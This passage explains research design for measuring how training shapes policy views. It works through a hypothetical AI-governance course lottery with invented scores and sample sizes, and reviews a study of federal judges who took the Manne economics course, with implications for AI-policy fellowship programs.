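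A school with more applicants than places could use the same design for an AI-governance course. Applicants would choose a high or low chance of a place, and those who lost the lottery would take another elective. A year later, outside experts would score everyone's criticism of the same AI bill without knowing who had taken which course. With invented scores out of 100, the results might look like this:

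| | Took the AI-governance course | Took another course |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a high chance | 70 | 62 |
| Chose a low chance | 58 | 50 |

The course adds 8 points in each row. But a researcher who compared the keenest students who took it with the least keen who didn't would find a gap of 20 points, 12 of which come from selection. If scores have a standard deviation of 15, detecting the 8-point effect takes about 56 people in each group.

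The researchers must also test people who went into other work. Testing only those with AI policy jobs would reintroduce selection bias, because the course might affect who gets such a job. They could study jobs as a separate outcome, but this needs far more people. Detecting an increase from 20% to 30% in the share who enter AI policy takes roughly 300 people, or twelve classes of 25, in each group.

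The best evidence on real decisions comes from American judges. Between 1976 and 1999, almost half of all federal judges attended an intensive economics course at the Manne Economics Institute. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) used published appeals court opinions and 1 million criminal sentences to compare each judge's decisions before and after the course. This comparison keeps lasting differences between judges, such as their usual politics, from distorting the result.

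Ash and colleagues found that after the course, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often, favored weaker antitrust enforcement and imposed more or longer criminal sentences. The Intercept (2018), reporting on an earlier version of the study, described a sudden increase in votes against agencies on labor and environmental issues.

Judges still chose to apply, and some may have done so just as they were losing faith in regulation. That explanation is less likely because the course often had more applicants than places and admitted judges in the order they applied, so judges couldn't fully control when they attended. The results also held when Ash and colleagues accounted for factors that predicted when judges attended.

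Judges who took the Manne course moved toward their teachers' outlook, as Pakistani officials did in the AI workshops. Corporations helped pay for the Manne course, so Horizon's critics have good reason to look at what fellows learn in training as well as who pays their salaries. But the same amount of learning would probably change much less policy among new legislative fellows, because a federal judge has a vote in every case and a job for life, while a fellow writes memos for a supervisor who can ignore them.
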